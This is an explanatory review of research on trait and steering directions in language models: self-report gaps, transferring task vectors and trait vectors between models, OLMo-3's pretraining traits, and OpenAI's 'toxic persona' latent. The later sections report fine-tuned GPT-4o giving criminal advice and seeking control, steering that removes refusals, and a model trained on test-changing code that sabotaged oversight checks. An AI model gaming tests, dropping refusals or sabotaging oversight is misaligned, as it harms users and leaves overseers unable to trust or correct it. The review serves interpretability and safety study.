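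Experiments with prompts suggest that a model's self-description can change without a matching change in its behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) told instruction-tuned models to adopt an agreeable personality. This strongly raised the models' agreeableness scores on a questionnaire (a regression coefficient of 3.95) but had no detectable effect on sycophancy (0.03), measured by whether a model gave up its answer to a moral dilemma after being told that the user disagreed. Across twelve models, only about 24% of the links they tested between questionnaire scores and behaviour were statistically significant. Of these significant links, 52% were in the direction found in humans, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

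The Big Five are perhaps too broad, since they predict specific actions poorly in people as well. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked eleven models about their intentions and attitudes towards a specific behaviour. When the behaviour was tested later in the same conversation, these answers had an average correlation of 0.40 with risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty. Of 88 correlations between Big Five scores and behaviour, only three were significant, two of them in the wrong direction. But when the test took place in a separate conversation, sycophancy's link with the stated intentions and attitudes collapsed, so the models had probably been following their own earlier answers.

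Models' self-reports can fail to predict their behaviour even when the questionnaire doesn't rely on the human vocabulary of the Big Five. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a questionnaire written for language models, with items on habits such as refusing too often. The models described themselves consistently, but their answers did not predict their behaviour. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), self-reports from 25 models poorly predicted even their choices in scenarios derived from the statements they had rated.

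None of these experiments involved editing weights, and fine-tuning may change behaviour that a prompt does not. One could test this by adding the high-agreeableness vector to a model and counting how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Without such a test, we know only that the personality vectors affect how a model portrays a person, not whether they affect how it acts.

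### Why a vector misses its target in a different base

The models that received the personality vectors all descend from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The same vector would probably have little useful effect in a separately pretrained model, because the units inside a neural network have no fixed order.

A network with two hidden units is enough to show this. ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Model A computes

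h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₂), y = 2h₁ + h₂,

and model B has the same units in the opposite order:

h₁ = ReLU(x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁), y = h₁ + 2h₂.

Both compute y = 2 ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), so they give the same output for every input. Suppose fine-tuning raises the output weight of A's first unit from 2 to 3, so that A responds more strongly to x₁. The task vector for the two output weights is (1, 0). For the input (1, 0), A's output rises from 2 to 3.

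In B, however, the first unit responds to x₂. Adding (1, 0) to B's output weights gives y = 2h₁ + 2h₂. This raises the output for the input (0, 1) from 1 to 2 and leaves the output for (1, 0) at 2, so it changes B's response to x₂ instead of x₁. Swapping the entries of the task vector in the same way as the units fixes this. Adding (0, 1) gives y = h₁ + 3h₂, which is the same function that A learned.

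The same holds for a layer of any size. If P is a matrix that reorders the units, one can replace the weights W₁ before the units and W₂ after them by

W₁ → PW₁, W₂ → W₂Pᵀ,

without changing what the network computes. This is called permutation symmetry. Ten units already have 3,628,800 possible orders, and nothing makes two separate pretraining runs settle on the same one.

Post-training, by contrast, keeps the units in the same positions. According to *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026), the weights of post-trained models have a cosine similarity above 0.99 with those of their base models. Randomly reordering the attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention step) reduced the similarity for the attention weights to between 0.07 and 0.15, although reordering heads need not change what the model computes. So a vector from one fine-tune of Llama applies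 to the same units in another.

### Finding the matching units

The most direct fix is to look for the reordering that makes the two base models most alike and apply it to the task vector. This is called re-basin, because it moves one model into the "basin" of low loss around the other. For each layer, it looks for the reordering P that maximises the dot product between the reordered weights of A and the weights of B. Solving for all layers together is intractable, so the usual procedure, Git Re-Basin, improves one layer at a time while holding the others fixed.

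Transformers make this harder. A reordering must not mix units from different attention heads, because each head computes its own attention pattern. Each layer's output must also be in the same order as the residual stream it is added to. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) keeps heads separate by matching whole heads first, then reordering units only within each matched pair. It compares heads by the singular values of their weight matrices, which do not depend on the order of the units. To keep the layer's output and the residual stream in the same order, it adds an extra reordering to the residual connection.

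They tested this method, TransFusion, on two versions of CLIP with the same architecture but different pretraining data. Adding the unchanged task vector at full scale lowered accuracy on satellite images by 7.6 percentage points and on house numbers by 22.0. After reordering, the same vectors raised accuracy by 5.0 and 3.6 points. The receiving model started at 49% and 46%, and the original fine-tunes scored well above 95%, so these gains were only about a tenth of what fine-tuning could have added.

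### Rotating the vector

Two models may also spread the same information over their units in different mixtures, which reordering the units can't undo. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this in two CLIP models. By one measure that doesn't depend on coordinates, the models agreed closely on which inputs are similar, but the cosine between their activations for the same image was very low. A rotation fitted to the activations raised the cosine substantially.

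Kawamoto, Endo and Kera (2025), in *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment*, learned such a rotation for each layer from 100 labelled images per task. Average accuracy on eight tasks was 51.8% for the untouched model, 51.5% with the unrotated task vectors and 71.9% with the rotated ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same labelled images reached 72.9%, so most of the improvement may have come from the labels rather than the task vectors.

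*Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) describes a method, Theseus, that fits the rotations without labels. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues ran the same inputs through both models and recorded the activations before and after each layer. They then computed the rotation R_in that best maps A's input activations onto B's, and R_out for the output activations. The translated task vector is

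τ_B = R_out τ_A R_inᵀ.

Read from right to left, this expression converts an input from B into A's coordinates, applies A's learned update and converts the result back to B's coordinates. For a rank-one change baᵀ, it rotates the detector a and the written vector b separately, giving (R_out b)(R_in a)ᵀ. The aim is to reproduce the update's effect on activations, regardless of the individual weights. The method also works between models of different widths, using rectangular matrices in place of rotations.

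The experiment with a wider model included a control that the experiment with labelled images lacks, a random update sent through the fitted maps. The random update raised average accuracy by at most 0.4 points, while the real task vectors raised it by 5.8 to 7.9 points with the same amount of data. So the gain depends on what the source model learned, not just on the fitted maps.

Son and colleagues refined the method by fitting R_in to activations and R_out to gradients, which require labels. They did this because a task vector is roughly a sum of gradient descent steps. For a layer that turns x into Wx, each step changes W by −ηgxᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss at the layer's output, so the sum has activations on the input side and gradients on the output side. The untouched model had an average accuracy of 62.2%. With 100 samples, correcting only the input side lowered this to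 61.2%, correcting only the output side raised it to 70.5%, and correcting both raised it to 79.7%.

### Keeping only the entries that help

*Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) presents GradFix, a method that filters the task vector instead of translating it. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues computed the gradient of the task's loss in the receiving model and deleted every entry of the task vector that would, to first order, increase this loss. If the task vector is (0.3, −0.2, 0.1) and the gradient is (−1, −2, 0.5), only the first entry is kept, because only its sign is opposite to the gradient's.

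With one labelled example per class, the masked vector raised average accuracy on five image tasks from 54.4% to 64.5%. Naive addition reached 54.8%, and fine-tuning reached 94.7%. In T5, a family of language models, the masked vector raised average accuracy on five text tasks from 43.5% to 58.5%, while naive addition lowered it to 42.1%.

The source model may not account for much of this, though. One variant kept only the size of each entry in the task vector and took all the signs from the receiving model's gradient. This discards the vector's direction almost entirely, yet accuracy was nearly the same at 64.2%. Fine-tuning on the same few images averaged only about 60%, so the source still contributes something, but that may be mainly information about which weights to change and by how much.

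### How much of the gain survives

The methods are easiest to compare on eight image tasks with two CLIP models of the same architecture. The first three rows below come from the Theseus experiments, and the last comes from Son and colleagues' experiments. All methods except TransFusion used five examples per class.

| Repair | Naive addition | After repair | Fine-tuning the receiving model | Share of the gain |
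|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering units (TransFusion) | +0.3 | +1.1 | +32.0 | 4% |
| Masking by gradient sign (GradFix) | +0.3 | +13.0 | +32.0 | 41% |
| Matching activations (Theseus) | +0.3 | +13.4 | +32.0 | 42% |
| Matching activations and gradients | −8.0 | +17.8 | +30.7 | 58% |

Naive addition looks harmless in the first three rows only because Rinaldi and colleagues chose the best scale for each vector. The best scale for a useless vector is close to zero, which leaves the receiving model almost unchanged. When Son and colleagues added the vectors at full scale, performance fell by eight points. The choice of scale may also explain why Theseus gained only 6.7 points when Son and colleagues ran it, half of what its inventors report.

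### Skills, but hardly any traits

Adding a weight vector directly to another model requires a shared base, or at least a base with matching coordinates. But these experiments show that up to about half of a fine-tune's benefit can survive a move to a different base, so some of what a task vector contains isn't specific to the model it came from.

However, almost all the evidence concerns skills such as recognising road signs or judging whether one sentence follows from another. The main test on open-ended text was summarisation, also a skill, where Theseus improved the receiving model's score by 36.5%. None of these groups moved a vector for toxicity or extraversion between differently pretrained models.

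The results may not carry over. A personality vector contains general chat behaviour as well as the trait, so a translation that preserves half of its effect could keep the chat behaviour and lose the extraversion. Repairs that use the receiving model's gradients have another problem. Moving toxicity with GradFix would require computing the gradient on toxic text, and a step against that gradient makes the model more toxic even without the source vector. A convincing test would fit the translation on neutral text and compare the trait vector with a random vector treated in the same way.

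*Turning the Spell Around* (2025) comes closest to moving a trait between models. It extracts a direction for safe behaviour from a model's activations and writes it into the weights. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct have residual streams of the same width, so each model's direction could be used in the other without translation. Each model did better on safety tests with the other's direction than with none, and the smaller model gained more from the larger one's direction than from its own. This should not work if the two models' coordinates are unrelated. Perhaps models from one developer have more in common than the CLIP models do, or perhaps many directions would have made these models more cautious. A test with a random direction could have checked the second explanation. The discussion of OLMo-3 covers attempts to move activation directions between model families.

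Some evidence also comes from behaviour alone. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measures how well a persona's effect on a post-trained model's answers can be predicted from the same persona's effects in other models. Its effects in another post-trained model, rescaled once, accounted for a median of 47% of the effect on new questions, measured by squared size. Its effects in the model's own pretrained base accounted for 62% to 79%. The other post-trained model was a significantly worse predictor than the base in 40 of 42 pairings, and the one pairing that favoured it involved two models post-trained from the same base.

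## Evil, sycophancy and other traits traced through the training of OLMo-3

Personality vectors work in several fine-tunes of Llama, but this doesn't show that the base model had a direction for each trait before fine-tuning. Looking for trait directions during pretraining is a more direct test. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did this with OLMo-3-7B, for which the Allen Institute for AI released checkpoints from throughout pretraining. They extracted directions for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behaviour at 17 of these checkpoints and used them to steer the post-trained versions of the model.

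### Extraction from a model that only continues text

A pretrained checkpoint can't reliably follow an instruction to play an evil character, so the group gave it the beginning of a text to continue. The text describes a man called Alex, who either wants only to make others suffer or has strong ethics and likes to help. It ends with the question about the lost wallet, rewritten as the unfinished sentence "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". As usual, a judge model, here GPT-4.1-mini, filters the continuations, and the vector is the difference between the mean activations for the trait and for the opposite character, at a layer in the middle of the model or somewhat later.

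For most traits, the vector added in steering was about half as long as a typical activation in the model being steered. This scaling matters because activation lengths change a lot during pretraining, so a vector of fixed length could be far too strong at one checkpoint and have almost no effect at another.

The effect is the rise in the average trait score, in points out of 100, across ten continuations of each of 20 new situations that don't describe Alex's character. Two human raters agreed with the judge in 91% of comparisons between a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer.

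### When each trait appears

The text from the checkpoint at 4.2 billion tokens was too incoherent to extract vectors from. At 8.4 billion tokens, some continuations were coherent, but they were not evil enough to pass the filter. The first usable vectors came at 12.6 billion tokens, within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The traits may have had directions earlier, but this method can't find a direction until the model can write text that shows the trait.

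| Trait | First usable vector | Effect at that checkpoint | Effect at the end of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 12.6 billion tokens | +9.7 | +16.5 |
| Sycophantic | 12.6 billion tokens | +12.1 | +16.2 |
| Impolite | 12.6 billion tokens | +16.9 | +38.1 |
| Humorous | 21.0 billion tokens | +1.2 (not significant) | +5.3 |

Humour first had a significant effect at 29.4 billion tokens, but extraction failed again at the next checkpoint. The group suggests that cruelty is common and simple in online text, while humour needs skills that the model learns slowly.

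The measurements are noisy. The sycophancy effect was 42.5 points at 415 billion tokens but 13.6 at 3 trillion, and it was not significant at four of the first seven checkpoints that yielded a vector. The early onset is still credible because three traits show it and the effects recur at later checkpoints.

Two controls support this. The group steered with random vectors as long as the real ones, and with difference-of-means vectors computed after randomly swapping the labels "trait" and "opposite" among the continuations. At the five checkpoints where they ran both controls, the real vectors had effects three to ten times as large as the control vectors. The random and shuffled vectors usually made the model slightly less sycophantic.

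### Early vectors in the finished assistant

OLMo-3's post-training had three stages and produced OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning then rewards answers that a program can check. The group steered the final model with vectors from the pretraining checkpoints, without translating them.

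| Trait | Earliest vector | Vector from 1.25 trillion tokens | Vector from the end of pretraining | Instruct's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | +0.1 | +1.0 | +11.3 | +19.4 |
| Sycophantic | +4.7 | +9.0 | +7.1 | +20.1 |
| Impolite | +0.8 | +2.3 | +9.6 | +20.6 |
| Humorous | +0.2 | 0.0 | +1.2 | +8.6 |

These effects are much weaker than the paper suggests when it claims that very early vectors remain effective after post-training. The earliest evil vector raised the score by 0.09 points, which is statistically significant but negligible. Impolite vectors from before 3 trillion tokens, about halfway through pretraining, had no significant effect. Only the sycophantic vectors had a noticeable effect on the assistant from the start.

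Vectors from the end of pretraining did better, with 58% of the effect of the assistant's own vectors for evil, 47% for impoliteness, 35% for sycophancy and 13% for humour. The comparison is rough for impoliteness, because the group used a different layer and steered more strongly with the pretraining vectors. They also don't report random controls for the post-trained models, so it's harder to tell how much of a small effect is specific to the trait.

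### Which stage suppresses which trait

The effect of one fixed vector, taken from the end of pretraining, shows how each stage changes the model's response to the same push.

| Trait | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | +24.0 | +12.6 | +11.3 |
| Sycophantic | +9.8 | +7.7 | +7.1 |
| Impolite | +20.0 | +10.3 | +9.6 |
| Humorous | +6.4 | +3.2 | +1.2 |

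DPO roughly halved the effect for every trait except sycophancy, which fell by about a fifth. Reinforcement learning changed little apart from humour.

The group also extracted a new vector from the model at each stage and used it to steer that same model. The effect for impoliteness fell from 38.1 at the end of pretraining to an insignificant 2.5 after SFT, while the effects for evil and sycophancy rose and did not fall until DPO. They conclude that SFT suppresses impoliteness, because its example answers are polite, and that DPO suppresses evil and sycophancy.

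The conclusion about SFT is doubtful. The pretraining vector still raised the SFT model's impoliteness by 20 points, so the model could still be steered towards rudeness. Perhaps the vector extracted from the SFT model was poor, although the stronger steering may also explain part of the difference. A smaller steering effect also means only that the model is harder to steer. It doesn't measure how often the model is rude without steering.

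### The replication on Apertus-8B

Apertus-8B is an open multilingual model from Swiss universities, with different training data and a different tokenizer from OLMo-3. Its earliest public checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of pretraining, which is too late to confirm the very early onset seen in OLMo-3. At that checkpoint, the evil and impolite vectors already had significant effects (+10.9 and +22.9), while the effect of the sycophancy vector (+8.5) narrowly missed significance.

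Transfer to the post-trained Apertus again depended on the trait. Evil vectors never raised its evil score by more than 9.2 points, and the one from the end of pretraining added only 4.5. The effect of impolite vectors was mostly small until 2.1 trillion tokens, then jumped to 29 points at the next checkpoint and stayed above 23. The effect of sycophantic vectors reached 30 points at 1.7 trillion tokens and, with one exception, remained strong. Results from both models support the claim that vectors from late pretraining transfer, but not that vectors from the earliest checkpoints transfer for all traits.

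### How vectors with a cosine of 0.3 can do the same job

The earliest vectors in OLMo-3 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. That is far above the chance level of about 0.016 for a residual stream of this width, but the vectors are still more than 70 degrees apart, so the fact that early vectors transfer needs explaining.

Most of the early vectors have little effect on the Instruct model. If only the component along the final direction mattered, and the effect were proportional to it, the cosine between the two vectors would give an early vector about 30% of the final vector's effect at equal length. The earliest evil vector had 1% and the earliest impolite vector 8%. The earliest sycophantic vector had 66%, but in the group's two-dimensional map of the vectors, it was also the one that stayed closest to its starting point during pretraining.

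Two vectors with a low cosine can also have a large component in common. For example, (1, 1.5, 0) and (1, 0, 1.5) have the same length and a cosine of 0.31. If only the first coordinate affects the behaviour, they steer it equally well.

Another experiment by Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggests that trait vectors contain a lot that is unrelated to the trait. They extracted three evil vectors from the final pretrained checkpoint, using character descriptions, dialogues and short stories. All pairwise cosines were below 0.5, even though the vectors came from the same model. Yet on dialogue prompts, the three vectors raised the evil score by 21.5, 18.8 and 25.5 points. Each vector presumably includes features of the kind of text it came from. Replacing the judge with another model hardly changed the vectors (cosines of at least 0.93), so judging errors are not the main reason for the low cosines.

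Some of the differences are relevant to the trait, however. Evil vectors from different kinds of text produced different mixtures of sadism, cruelty as a means to an end, and harm in the name of an ideal. Sadism also became more common in the evil continuations as OLMo-3's pretraining went on, so the early and late vectors may represent somewhat different versions of evil.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make the argument about ballast general. To first order, adding v to the activations changes the model's output by Jv, where the matrix J contains the output's derivatives with respect to the activations. If Jw = 0 for some vector w, then

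J(v + w) = Jv,

so v and v + w have the same effect, however different they look. If J has many such directions, behaviour alone can't single out one true steering vector.

Their experiments are weaker than their argument. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they compared difference-of-means vectors with the main axis of variation in the activations. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but steering with either vector produced outputs that scored about the same on traits such as politeness. Two vectors that point in largely opposite directions should not both make a text more positive. A simpler explanation is that neither vector changed the text much, and any two vectors would look equivalent in that case.

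A moderate cosine doesn't guarantee that steering will have an effect either. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect what led to its answer. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different test situations had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 with one another, but steering with them had no effect on behaviour. One could settle the matter for OLMo-3 by splitting an early vector into its component along the final vector and the remainder, then steering with each separately. If the remainder also made the model sycophantic, the trait would have a second direction that the cosine doesn't capture.

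### One lineage, not several fine-tunes

OLMo-3 was post-trained in sequence, with DPO starting from the SFT model and reinforcement learning starting from the DPO model. A vector that steers the SFT model will probably steer the two later models as well, so the three results are not independent evidence that a direction recurs. Independent evidence would require several fine-tunes trained separately from the same pretrained checkpoint.

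The final pretraining vectors come from text that the base model wrote before any post-training, and three of the four still have a clear effect on the assistant. This makes it unlikely that post-training builds these traits from nothing. Without ablation, though, we don't know whether the assistant's ordinary sycophancy depends on the sycophancy direction.

The refusal direction, which controls whether a model declines a request, persists through post-training less well than some others. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared this direction in pretrained and post-trained versions of the same models. It found that post-training changed the direction, and that the pretrained version had only a limited effect on the post-trained model. Developers use post-training to teach models to refuse harmful requests, so the refusal direction may change more than the direction for a trait that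 is already common in human writing.

### Moving directions to another family

If models inherit trait directions only through the weights, a separately pretrained model should have no corresponding direction, or at least none that researchers could find using the first model. Several groups have tested this by translating directions between models.

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, describe a direction by its relation to 300 fixed texts, called anchors. They ran the anchors through each model, centred the activations and rescaled them to length one. A direction then becomes a list of 300 numbers, one dot product for each anchor. To rebuild it in a new model, they added up that model's own anchor activations, using these numbers as weights. If a direction has the values 0.6, 0.1 and −0.2 for three anchors, the rebuilt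 vector is

v = 0.6a₁ + 0.1a₂ − 0.2a₃,

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the new model's activations for the same three texts. The two models need not have the same width.

In a comparison of ten directions in five instruction-tuned models, the lists for the same direction had an average cosine of 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi. The values ranged from 0.75 to 0.89 for sycophancy and from 0.86 to 0.94 for toxicity. With Gemma, the average over all ten directions was only 0.19.

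The data don't fully match the trait labels, though. The toxicity direction is the difference between toxic internet comments and news articles, so it also includes the difference between comments and news. For sycophancy and toxicity, Kim and Han tested only whether a classifier trained on other models could recognise the relevant texts from the new model's activations. It did so almost perfectly in the four similar families, but this doesn't show that the sycophancy direction can make a model sycophantic.

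For refusal they did steer. They averaged the directions from the other four models and rebuilt the result in Mistral-7B. They then compared a push against the direction with an equally strong push along it:

| Test in Mistral-7B | Translated vector | Mistral's own vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, WildJailbreak | +22 points | +31 | +3 |
| Refusal, JailbreakBench | +43 points | +44 | +7 |
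| Refusal, XSTest | +46 points | +55 | +2 |

The "refusal rate" is the share of answers that a safety classifier rated as safe. Much of the change in this rate came from steering against refusal. On XSTest, for example, the rate was 86% without steering, and the translated vector lowered it to 54% in one direction and raised it to 100% in the other. For sentiment and for anger versus joy, the translated vector had a little under half the effect of Mistral's own vector.

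Refusal may have transferred so well because of the anchors. Eighty of them come from safety benchmarks, and many of those are harmful requests. If the source models give the harmful anchors positive weights and the others negative weights, the rebuilt vector is close to a difference of means between harmful and harmless texts in Mistral itself. The source models would then mostly be supplying labels for which anchors are harmful, rather than a direction.

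### Fitting a map between two models

A map fitted without any examples of the trait avoids this problem. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) ran 10 million tokens of general text through the pretrained models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They then fitted a matrix A and an offset p so that

h(9B) ≈ A h(2B) + p.

With widths of 2,304 and 3,584, the matrix has about 8.3 million entries. For the instruction-tuned versions, they fitted another map with some chat data added.

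They translated steering vectors for 13 multiple-choice tests, on traits such as narcissism and openness, from the small model to the large one. The large model's answers under the translated vectors correlated with its answers under its own vectors at 0.73 to 0.98. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because they are calculated across questions and a model tends to prefer the same answers whatever the intervention. The correlation would be 1 if neither vector had any effect.

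Their test on refusal is more informative. A translated vector made the instruction-tuned model comply with harmful requests about as readily as the model's own vector did, though with only 15 answers at each steering strength. Bello and colleagues also added the offset p to the translated vectors, which is unnecessary. A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so the offset cancels:

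(Ah₁ + p) − (Ah₂ + p) = A(h₁ − h₂).

By leaving it in, they gave every translated vector the same extra component.

Bello and colleagues expected such maps to work between models with the same tokenizer and similar training data. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted maps between post-trained models from three families, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral texts made from Wikipedia sentences, then used them to translate directions for truthfulness and sentiment. For a fair comparison, they adjusted the strength of each vector so that it changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. Translated vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors.

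Directions for detecting a concept transferred between models more reliably than directions for steering, keeping 81% to 91% of their above-chance accuracy. A direction from one model can therefore work well for detecting truthful texts in another but less well for making its answers truthful. The map between the models may account for part of the loss, since it explained 48% to 70% of the variance in activations on neutral text but only 13% to 47% on texts about the two concepts.

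These results also cast doubt on Kim and Han's finding that Gemma is an outlier. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiment, vectors transferred to and from Gemma much as they did for the other models, and Gemma's sentiment vector worked well in Qwen. The two groups used different versions of Gemma, but the disagreement could also come from their methods. Activations in Gemma-3 are far larger than in the other two models. If a few axes dominate those activations, cosines with anchors could be misleading, while a fitted map can correct for the difference in scale.

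A rotation can be enough to transfer steering vectors from one model to another. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) reports that rotated vectors came within 5.6 points of the receiving model's own vectors on the paper's measure of steering success, and did better than vectors transferred by linear regression.

### What a shared base saves

The main practical difference is in what one has to learn before moving a direction.

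| Move | What one must learn first | Effect compared with the receiving model's own vector |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3, end of pretraining to Instruct | Only the steering strength | 35% to 58% for three traits, 13% for humour |
| Four families to Mistral | Activations for 300 anchors | 71% to 98% for refusal, about 45% for sentiment and emotion |
| Between Llama, Qwen and Gemma | A linear map from 12,800 neutral texts | 44% to 93% for truthfulness and sentiment |

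The traits and measures differ, so we can't rank the methods by their percentages. Still, the translated vectors work surprisingly well compared with those used within one lineage. Weight vectors also needed translation to move between bases. A shared base seems to matter mainly because it keeps the coordinates similar enough for vectors to transfer without translation.

OLMo-3 and Apertus each developed directions for evil, impoliteness and sycophancy during pretraining, probably because both learned from large amounts of human writing. Fine-tunes of one base model could therefore share a trait direction both because they inherited its coordinates from the base and because most language models learn the trait. Fitting a map between OLMo-3's pretrained and Instruct versions would help separate these explanations. If vectors translated through the map worked much better than unchanged ones,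 post-training would have moved the coordinates while leaving the trait largely intact.

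## The "toxic persona" feature in misaligned fine-tunes of GPT-4o

Moskvoretskii and colleagues chose four traits in advance and looked for their directions in OLMo-3. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI instead started with misaligned fine-tunes of GPT-4o and searched for what had changed in all of them. They found a direction that became more active in every misaligned fine-tune they compared, and steering the original GPT-4o along it made the model misaligned. They believe the direction existed before the fine-tuning, partly because they found it with a tool trained on the pretrained model.

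### Wrong advice in eight fields

The group applied full fine-tuning to the released GPT-4o, an instruction-tuned checkpoint. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, GPT-4o also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. In one example, a user gets frequent nosebleeds after visiting the sauna. The correct answer recommends fluids, a saline spray and a doctor. The obviously wrong one recommends more time in the sauna, so that the body gets used to the heat. The subtly wrong one recommends a daily aspirin beforehand to thin the blood. They trained each fine-tune on one kind of answer from one field. Two further datasets contained code, one insecure and the other secure.

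The test had 44 open-ended questions and used a stricter judge than the standard test. An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The group replaced incoherent answers with new samples, so each score is the share of coherent answers that were misaligned and is not comparable with rates from the standard test.

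Models fine-tuned on obviously wrong answers in mathematics, science, health and car maintenance scored 56% to 62%, and those fine-tuned on subtly wrong answers scored 60% to 71%. Fine-tuning on insecure code led to a score of 20%, while the original GPT-4o and the fine-tunes on correct data scored zero. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the work, gives an example from a model fine-tuned on wrong car advice. When asked for ten ways to get money quickly, the model began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

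The small gap between subtle and obvious errors may come from the scoring. Models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which the group counted as incoherent and replaced. The code fine-tunes often answered with code, which doesn't count as misaligned, and their data came from a different procedure, so their lower score is only weak evidence that training on code itself causes less misalignment.

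### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent or a feature. Its direction dᵢ is fixed after training, while its activation zᵢ depends on the token and is nearly always zero. Training uses no predefined list of concepts and adjusts the directions so that the sum comes as close to x as possible with only a few latents active.

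Limiting the number of active latents tends to make the directions match patterns that recur in the data. With only the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), representing the activation (3, 4) takes two latents, at strengths 3 and 4. If activations often point this way, it is better to add a third direction, (0.6, 0.8), because a single latent at strength 5 is then enough. A dictionary can therefore hold many more directions than the space has dimensions.

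Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on the residual stream in the middle layer of the pretrained model behind GPT-4o, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. The autoencoder has 2.1 million latents, of which 64 are active at any token. To find out what a latent represents, they read the passages that activate it most. The label they give it is therefore an interpretation made after the latent is found, whereas finding a trait direction requires somebody to define the trait first.

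### From 2.1 million latents to ten

The group used the autoencoder to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, a method called model diffing:

1. They ran both models on the 44 test questions, averaged each latent's activation over the tokens, and subtracted the original's average from the fine-tune's.
2. They averaged this rise over nine misaligned fine-tunes, eight on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code, and numbered the latents by rank. Latent 10 is the one with the tenth-largest rise.
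3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the first 1,000 latents, using a push 0.4 times as long as a typical activation. For the 40 latents that caused the most misalignment, they then tried a range of strengths and chose the strongest that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
4. They kept the ten latents with the largest effect and tested whether steering against them made the misaligned fine-tunes behave better.

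| Latent | Typical text | Misalignment when steering GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Toxic speech by dubious characters | 57% |
| 89 | Sarcastic bad advice | 43% |
| 31 | Sarcasm and satire in reported speech | 38% |
| 55 | Sarcasm in fiction | 23% |
| 340 | "What not to do" | 15% |
| 274 | Conflict in fan fiction | 9% |
| 401 | Mixed fiction and narration | 8% |
| 249 | Understatement | 7% |
| 269 | Scathing reviews | 6% |
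| 573 | First-person narrative | 6% |

### What latent 10 does

In pretraining text, latent 10 is most active on quotations from morally dubious people. One of the top passages is a transcript of two German servicemen in the Second World War laughing about an attack on a crowded market square. Another, from fan fiction, has a character plotting to force Harry Potter into marriage. In chats with GPT-4o, the latent is most active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's restrictions), especially those that ask the model to play an unrestricted character. Its peak activation was higher on a jailbreak of this kind than on an ordinary instruction 96% of the time, and higher than on a jailbreak that used another method 93% of the time. This is why Wang and colleagues call it a "toxic persona" latent, a representation of a type of character rather than a single trait.

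When OpenAI steered GPT-4o along latent 10, the model answered like a comic-book villain. When asked for one wish, it wished for unlimited control over everybody's lives. Steering against the latent reduced misalignment in the fine-tunes. OpenAI reports that misalignment almost disappeared in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. Steering strongly enough to cause misalignment also makes some answers incoherent or causes them to stop abruptly.

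The rise in latent 10 separated all the models fine-tuned on incorrect data from all those fine-tuned on correct data. For several of the ten latents, the average activation on a single test question was enough to classify a model accurately. The separation was less clean for models fine-tuned on a mix of correct and incorrect data. Latent 10 rose substantially with only 5% incorrect answers, while the misalignment score stayed at zero, so a monitor based on latent 10 would have flagged models that passed the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect answers for health and 75% for code.

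The group regards this as a possible early warning, and one experiment supports this view. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheat, for example by changing the tests. This model also scored zero for misalignment, but its latent 10 activation was raised. In other tests, where removing a safety check would help it reach a goal, it sabotaged oversight 46% of the time, compared with 23% for a control trained on honest solutions.

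### One direction or several

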